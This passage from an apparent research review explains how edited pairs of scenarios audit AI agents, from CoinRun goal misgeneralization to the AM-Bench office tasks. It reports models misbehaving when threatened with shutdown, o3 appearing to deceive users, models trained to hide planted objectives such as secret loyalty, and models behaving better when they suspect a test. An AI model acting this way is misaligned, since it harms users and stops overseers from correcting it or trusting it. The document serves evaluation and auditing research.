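The tester could then try to estimate the size of the term. With c at 0.4 and x₀ at the smaller margin, ten extra points add 0.4 · (2/π) · arctan(10/19), or about 0.12, to the utility. Each percentage point of win probability is worth 0.02, so KataGo should give up as much as about six percentage points of win probability for the ten extra points. The tester could check this figure using positions where the larger capture carries a known risk, which would serve the same purpose as Amin and Singh's gambles. If the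 final score is uncertain, the predicted drop in win probability that KataGo would accept is smaller.

Without search, KataGo's stronger network kept the win in 92.6 per cent of one set of Husna and Müller's endgames, but found the locally most valuable move in only 82.4 per cent. They suggest that KataGo looks for any win. This is weak evidence against the score term, because the best possible result in these endgames was a win by half a point, so every winning move gives the same margin against perfect play. The score term can make little difference here unless someone changes komi or enlarges the areas at stake.

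### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and pits, and gets a reward only for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so heading for the end earned the same reward as heading for the coin. When they placed the coin at random, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end.

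An agent that runs to the right will touch some coins by accident, so these results need a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment on 50,000 new levels and compared the trained agent with a program that only made random rightward moves and jumps.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Trained agent | 59.13% |
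| ACE, pursuing both possible goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

With so many levels, chance can't explain the trained agent's lead of 3.63 points. But the agent had also learned to avoid monsters and pits, which would let it reach more coins without aiming for them. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it.

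ACE is a proprietary method that uses unrewarded levels to propose two goals that both fit the training. A person then sees one picture for each goal and picks the right picture. The choice takes only one bit of information because the pictures show situations where the goals conflict.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's evaluations. Such agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward, much like a policy network and a value network. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference.

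In a further edit, the researchers made the end wall permeable and found that the actor and the critic had learned different things. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor that followed it should have stopped there. But in all 114 cases where the actor reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its evaluations alone would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

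Varying the coin's position in training largely prevents the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of levels helped greatly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

### Moving the cheese

Langosco and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a simulated mouse that gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent went to that corner even after they moved the cheese. Varying the cheese's position during training within a larger area around the corner made the agent more likely to go to the cheese.

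In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these agents, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares. They collected about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes.

Three distances predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese: from the corner to the cheese, and from the decision square to the cheese both in steps and in a straight line. The straight-line distance mattered even after allowing for the number of steps, although the agent can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the maze determines which one it follows. A single edited maze could therefore have suggested either goal,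 depending on where the tester put the cheese.

They also found 11 channels in the middle of the network that track the cheese. Replacing their activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the agent's preferred action at the decision square in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. As a control, they used activity from different mazes with the cheese in the same place, and the preferred action changed in 11 per cent. Changing one of the layer's 32,768 activations was often enough to send the agent towards a new target. But moving the cheese itself redirected the agent more reliably than any of these internal changes, so other channels are also involved.

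### What an edit has to separate

Moving the coin was informative because the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. An edit helps identify an agent's goal only if it separates things that went together in training, so that two possible goals call for different actions. Moving the coin couldn't show whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right, because both goals still called for the same actions, so the researchers needed the permeable wall to find out.

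The agent also has to remain competent after the edit. If an agent misses the coin because it falls into a pit, that does not show that it has another goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this by measuring how well agents do in levels where the goals agree and how successfully they pursue the suspected wrong goal in levels where the goals conflict.

Means and ends often go together in training, which makes them easy to confuse. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

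A chess player with more material usually wins, so ordinary games may not show whether an engine pursues material or victory. A tester could compare a position where a queen sacrifice forces mate with a copy where one small change lets the enemy king escape. An engine that plays to win should sacrifice the queen only in the first position, and one that plays for material should keep it in both. Removing a knight can't separate these goals, because it usually reduces both material and the chance of winning.

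## Using edited pairs to audit agents outside board games

A tester can also take an agent that answers email, writes code or moves a robot arm, change one detail of its situation, and see whether it acts differently. Such audits are usually meant to find out whether an agent behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and why. Most published work of this kind is on large language models, which write text and can also send messages or run commands when connected to tools.

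### What made the method work in games

Edited pairs work well in Go and chess because an engine evaluates a position quickly and returns a number, and the rules determine exactly what an edit changes. A stronger engine can check the edit, and playing the game out shows who wins. Only some of these conditions hold for agents outside board games.

| Condition | Language-model agent | Agent in a simulator | Physical robot |
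|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap repeated queries | Yes for short answers, less so for long tasks | Yes | No, trials are slow and hard to repeat exactly |
| A numerical evaluation | Rarely for a whole plan | Often, if training produced a critic | Sometimes |
| Exact rules for what an edit changes | For files and permissions, not for wording | Yes | Only roughly |
| A referee | Only where people or programs can check the work | Sometimes | Rarely |
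| A final result | For some tasks, such as code with tests | Yes | For the task, less so for side effects |

CoinRun and the maze agent belong in the third column, which is partly why moving a coin or a piece of cheese gave clear results. Someone testing a robot can try the edits in a simulator first, but then has to check that the real robot responds the same way.

With a language-model agent, the tester usually has to run each version many times and count how often the agent takes a certain action. If the rates in two versions are p₁ and p₂, with n runs of each, the standard error of the difference is

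√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

With 30 runs of each version and rates near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between the rates is about 25 percentage points, and with 300 runs of each it is about 8. An effect that might show up in one pair of KataGo evaluations can therefore take hundreds of runs to detect in an agent.

The other main difficulty is that changing a word in an email can alter who seems to be at fault, how urgent the matter is and whether the story is believable. Removing a knight, by contrast, changes one square, and the side effects follow from the rules. Edits to a file, a permission or an account balance are easier to control than edits to wording.

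### Checking answers that nobody can verify

Fluri and colleagues applied their consistency checks to language models as well as chess engines. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events years away, so nobody could check the answers at the time. The table shows how often related forecasts broke a consistency rule by more than 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | What the rule requires | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
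|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording the question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts of a sports record or a running total move only one way over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) · P(B) equals P(B given A) · P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

They also asked the models the same question four times without rewording it, to measure how much the answers varied by chance. This randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the large paraphrasing failures. Both models are long out of date, so the percentages are of little use for judging current ones, but the design still works.

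A model that passes one check may still fail others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together, its negation failures fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but its paraphrasing failures rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent.

In a second test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether 1,560 real suspects should get bail. For each suspect, Fluri and colleagues made ten altered criminal records, some better and some worse, by changing the number of earlier crimes or the seriousness of the current charge. A worse record should never help a suspect, but for 78 of them, or 5 per cent, the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. As with replacing a rook with a queen, the tester knows which way the edit should push the judgement but not how far, and can find these errors without knowing who deserves bail.

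A third test used a smaller model that predicts whether a legal case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact that the model's last layer attended to most flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. Access to the network's internals helped the researchers find the worst failures, as the genetic search did in chess.

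### Editing an agent's situation

Consistency checks find errors, but a tester can also find out what makes an agent misbehave by removing a possible cause and seeing whether the misbehaviour stops. In *AM-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 35 office tasks in which an agent comes across a threat, such as a plan to shut it down, and an opportunity to respond harmfully. They then removed the threat, the opportunity or both. They ran ten models on the tasks, 25 times per task. Another language model judged whether each agent had misbehaved. The table gives the rates for six of the ten models.

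| Model | Threat and opportunity | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3% | 9.5% | 31.2% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1% | 6.7% | 18.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3% | 2.3% | 18.1% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The last column shows that when the tasks contain neither feature, the agents rarely misbehave and the judge rarely reports misbehaviour. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, adding the threat raises the misbehaviour rate by 27.6 points when there is an opportunity and by 34.6 when there isn't. The effects of the threat and the opportunity are roughly additive, so the threat matters even without the opportunity.

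That is odd, because an agent without an opportunity should have no way to misbehave. Gemini may have found other opportunities in the tasks, in which case the edit didn't remove everything it was meant to. The judge may also have erred. It agreed well with a human expert on 105 sampled responses, but Zhang and colleagues found that it often mistook neutral phrases for malicious ones. GPT-5.4 mini's higher rate without the threat may be chance, since there are only 35 tasks and runs of the same task tend to resemble each other.

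#### Which detail matters

In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson made finer edits to a single task. The language model Kimi K2.5 has to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files include a legal review, which reveals that the company's main client uses the product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi added a warning to the email in 65 per cent of runs.

Replacing the review with mundane content reduced the rate to zero. Removing only the ethically troubling content lowered it to 35 per cent, about three times the effect of any other single edit. It fell to about 3 per cent only after several factors were removed together. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but lowered the rate once stronger factors were gone. The two knights that guard the same square pose the same problem, because removing one can have little effect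 while the other still guards the square.

They also changed who would receive the email. Kimi gave a warning in 88 per cent of runs when writing to the board, 29 per cent to a reporter, 23 per cent to a regulator and 11 per cent to landlords. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the recipient's financial stake matters. It may, but board members, unlike landlords, also have a right to see internal documents. A better pair would change only how much money the same recipient has at risk.

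The researchers recommend testing a suspected cause in several unrelated ways, because any one edit to a text may change more than intended. They also warn against relying on the model's own account of its motives. Kimi gave many motives at once, and the one it gave most often wasn't the one with the largest measured effect.

Even several edits may not establish why an agent behaved as it did. In another task, o3, a model from OpenAI, appeared to deceive its users, and edits suggested that it was confused about what they wanted. In a later comment on *Why Did My Model Do That?*, one of the researchers describes this explanation as consistent with the evidence but far from conclusive. A tester who tries enough combinations of edits will nearly always find one that makes a behaviour disappear, so the result is much stronger evidence if the tester predicted which edit would work. *Model Incrimination*,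 a paper on the same problem, also argues that troubling behaviour does not establish bad intent, because confusion can produce it.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this kind of investigation in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026). Their program collects 30 responses to each prompt, and a language model picks out unexpected behaviour. An agent then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, with new responses each time, and a separate judge scores how well the results support the agent's explanation. In one case, a model made a mistake in a random-number function, apparently because the function's inputs had misleading names. Renaming the inputs would test this. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects of the edits as fact, since the written explanations may be incomplete or partly wrong.

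### Exchange rates from a model's choices

Other researchers have tried to measure a model's values directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty. They assumed that each outcome has an average utility μ with some random variation σ, and fitted both to the choices:

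P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Φ converts the utility gap, relative to the variation, into a probability. The fit was good for the largest models, and fewer than 1 per cent of their sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

To get exchange rates, they varied the quantity N of each good X and fitted a curve:

U(N) = a · ln N + b

Two quantities are worth the same if their utilities are equal. For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States had the same measured utility as one in Japan.

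Such ratios can exaggerate a slight preference. If two goods have the same a, their exchange rate is e raised to the power (gap in b)/a. With a at 0.2, an invented but plausible figure, a gap of 0.46 gives a rate of ten to one, though that gap is small compared with the range of the fitted utilities, which run from about −3 to 3.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version stayed similar when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels of the options or put a long software task before the question. They also swapped the order of each pair. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever option came first. In either order, it took the money when they raised the amount to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They interpret picking whichever option comes first as indifference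 and count it as a 50–50 choice.

#### Are the preferences real?

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from 11 countries and changed only the answer scale. A four-point scale that forced a preference produced a ranking of countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair.

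This is strong evidence against treating the ten-to-one rate as a settled value. It doesn't prove that GPT-4o has no leaning, since its training may have taught it to give the neutral answer whenever one is available. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly. A forced choice may reveal a weak tendency that rarely affects what the model does when it has other options.

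Khan and colleagues also had models compare job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural style. Asking for reasons before the rating shifted the average preference between long-term and short-term thinking by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. Two testers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model if only one of them asked for reasons.

A single ranking may also be the wrong way to describe an agent's preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models on four sets of comparisons. In nearly all cases, they could rule out that the choices came from one ranking plus random noise. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete. A mixture of several consistent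 rankings often predicted the choices better.

However, some models also needed several rankings for the populations of US cities, which are facts. The rankings may therefore reflect different ways of guessing as much as different values. The models had at most 35 billion parameters, so the result doesn't directly contradict what Mazeika and colleagues found for the largest models. The possibility of several rankings is a reason to look at the individual runs of an edited pair as well as the average. A ten-point drop in how often an agent chooses an action could mean that every run became slightly less likely to choose it, or that one of several patterns of behaviour disappeared.

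### Stated choices and actions

A model's choices in a questionnaire may have little to do with what it does when given a task. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first fitted utilities for seven models, which predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fit. They then gave each model pairs of writing tasks that differed only in what a sponsor would fund if the text won a competition. One version promised an outcome the model ranked highly, and the other an outcome it ranked low. Judges who could not see the promises compared the texts.

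| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort, or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The interval for the first row is 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so the preferred outcome made no detectable difference. This result is convincing because the second row, a positive control, shows that the models could write better and the judges could tell. Without that control, finding no difference might only mean that the test was too insensitive.

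The last row shows that outcomes can matter. Models wrote worse when success would fund something plainly harmful, even after Zhou and Ackerman had removed outright refusals. The study also measured effort rather than decisions. A model might write equally well for either sponsor and still favour one when allocating the money itself, so auditors should test the kind of action they are concerned about.

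### Finding a behaviour nobody has suggested

Each edit so far began with a suspicion. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues instead ran blind audits, in which investigators had to work out the hidden objective a model had been trained with. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and most have learned not to admit it. Auditors can therefore check their findings against a known answer, as a Go tester can with KataGo's score setting.

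The auditor was another language model, which made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having a further model write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text. Tools that read or changed the network's activity did less well overall, and one that steered the model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

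The best auditing tools tried a wide range of inputs, much as the adversary did to find KataGo's cyclic flaw. Once an auditor suspects that a model is loyal to a certain country, the natural next step is to test it with an edited pair, two requests that differ only in the country's name.

#### What internals add

Access to the network can greatly help some audits. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's internal activity before and after extra training on a narrow topic. An agent given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only prompt the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details. But mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, so planted behaviours may be much easier to find than those that arise in normal training.

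Access to the network's internals helped less in identifying what causes a behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. None of the three tools for reading the network's activity improved on predictions made from the transcript alone. Their output usually included descriptions of both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. Anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see whether the behaviour changes.

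### When the model recognises a test

A language model may notice that a task is artificial and behave better than it otherwise would. Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that only notices that the setting is artificial from one that works out what the test measures and adjusts its behaviour. In fewer than 10 per cent of runs, Kimi wrote that it might be in a test. It gave warnings at about the same rate in those runs as in the others, which suggests that its suspicion made little difference.

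That comparison covers only suspicions that Kimi wrote down. Aditya and Gerson also left the suspicious runs out of their main analysis, which can introduce bias. If a harmful detail makes the model more suspicious, this removes more runs from the version with that detail than from the other. It is safer to report the results with and without the suspicious runs.

An edited pair offers some protection against an agent's suspicion that it is being tested, because suspicion that affects both versions equally mostly cancels out of the difference. But a difference of zero is weak reassurance if the agent has recognised the test, since it may behave perfectly in both versions and still behave badly outside the test. Zhang and colleagues try to avoid suspicion by letting the agent discover the threat in ordinary files, with no dramatic deadline. A tester can also add a remark to both versions to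 make the task look more like a test, and see whether the results change.

### When nobody can judge better

An agent may understand its work better than any available person or program, so nobody can judge whether its answers are correct. Auditors can instead check its answers against rules that hold whatever the truth is, as in the bail test. This catches an inconsistent agent but not one that is consistently wrong or dishonest.

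*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes using chess to practise judging advice from an AI that may be hostile. A player gets advice from a much stronger program, without being told whether it is designed to help them win or make them lose. A hostile program would have to suggest moves that look good and fail only later. Researchers could give players different ways of testing the advice, then use a strong engine, hidden from the players, to see which ways work. The paper reports no experiment, but edited pairs would be an obvious method to try. A player could ask for advice on two positions that differ by one piece, where they understand how that difference should affect the advice.

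### A worked example

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an agent avoids a shortcut because the shortcut would harm someone else. The agent has to produce a report for a company, on a server the company shares with a charity, and the disk is full. The agent can free space by deleting one of the charity's folders, which takes one command, or by compressing the company's files, which takes about twenty. The server's rules allow either.

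A note on the server describes two of the charity's folders. Folder A is on the full disk, and folder B is on another disk that the agent has no reason to touch. The three versions differ only in this note:

| Version | Folder A | Folder B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Spare copy | Spare copy |
| Real edit | Only copy | Spare copy |
| Control edit | Spare copy | Only copy |

The real edit and the control contain exactly the same words in a different order, so they should look about equally alarming and equally like a test. But only the real edit makes the shortcut destroy something the charity can't replace.

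1. Write 40 settings with different organisations, files and reports, and have people confirm that the versions differ only as intended.
2. In separate trial runs, keep only settings where the agent deletes folder A in roughly 30 to 70 per cent of runs of the original. An agent that never takes the shortcut leaves nothing to measure.
3. Check that the agent understands the note, by asking fresh copies what the charity would lose if folder A disappeared.
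4. Run each version 25 times, for 3,000 runs in total, and count deletions from the command log. No language model has to judge the result.
5. For each setting, subtract the control's deletion rate from the real edit's. Average these differences to get D, with a standard error of s/√40.

Before the main runs, the auditor decides to conclude that the harm matters if the 95 per cent interval for D lies entirely below −10 points and the control changes the original rate by less than 5 points. In this invented example, the agent deletes folder A in 62 per cent of original runs, 58 per cent of control runs and 21 per cent of runs with the real edit. D is 21 − 58, or −37 points. If the differences have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error is about 4 and the interval runs from about −45 to −29, so the result meets both conditions.

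The agent's choice then depends on the harm, but we still don't know why. It may avoid destroying any irreplaceable data, whoever owns it. To test this, the auditor can change folder A so that it holds the only copy of the company's own data. If the agent spares the folder just as often, harm to the charity has no special effect on its choice. The auditor can also run another pair with a statement in both versions that nobody reads the command log. If D shrinks towards zero, the agent's restraint depends on whether someone might find out. Even with the harm clearly stated, the agent deleted the folder about one time in five, which may worry the auditor more than D reassures them.

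If D is close to zero instead, the auditor needs a positive control, such as an instruction not to delete other people's files. If the instruction doesn't reduce deletions either, the test can't detect restraint. A claim that the harm makes almost no difference should rest on an interval that lies within about 5 points of zero, which would take roughly 100 settings with the same spread.

### What carries over

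The comparison itself works well outside board games. Control edits, repeated runs and predictions made in advance require only the ability to run the agent, and they matter more here than in chess because the side effects of wording are harder to foresee. Komi also has a rough counterpart. In the server task, the auditor can lengthen the slow route until the agent deletes the charity's only copy half the time. The number of extra commands then measures how much weight the agent gives to avoiding that harm. Unlike an exchange rate from a questionnaire, this number comes from what the agent does, but it holds only for that task.

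Some questions require access to the model's internals. Finding where in the network the word "only" affects the decision takes activation patching, which works well with versions that contain the same words in a different order. Activations may also show that the model represents its situation as a possible test, even when its written output never mentions this. The auditor then has to change those activations to find out whether they affect what the agent does.

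Attribution works poorly outside board games because a story can't be divided into separate pieces the way a chess position can. Removing one sentence can make the next one meaningless. Even with six separable details, keeping or removing each gives 64 versions, or 6,400 runs at 100 per version. That is practical for a short office task but far too many for a physical robot.

The exact equivalences of chess and Go don't exist outside board games. A rotated Go board has the same value by the rules of the game, but two wordings of a request are equivalent only because people judge them to be. An auditor can also play a board game to the end to see whether a move was right, but can't do the same for a decision about bail or about warning investors.
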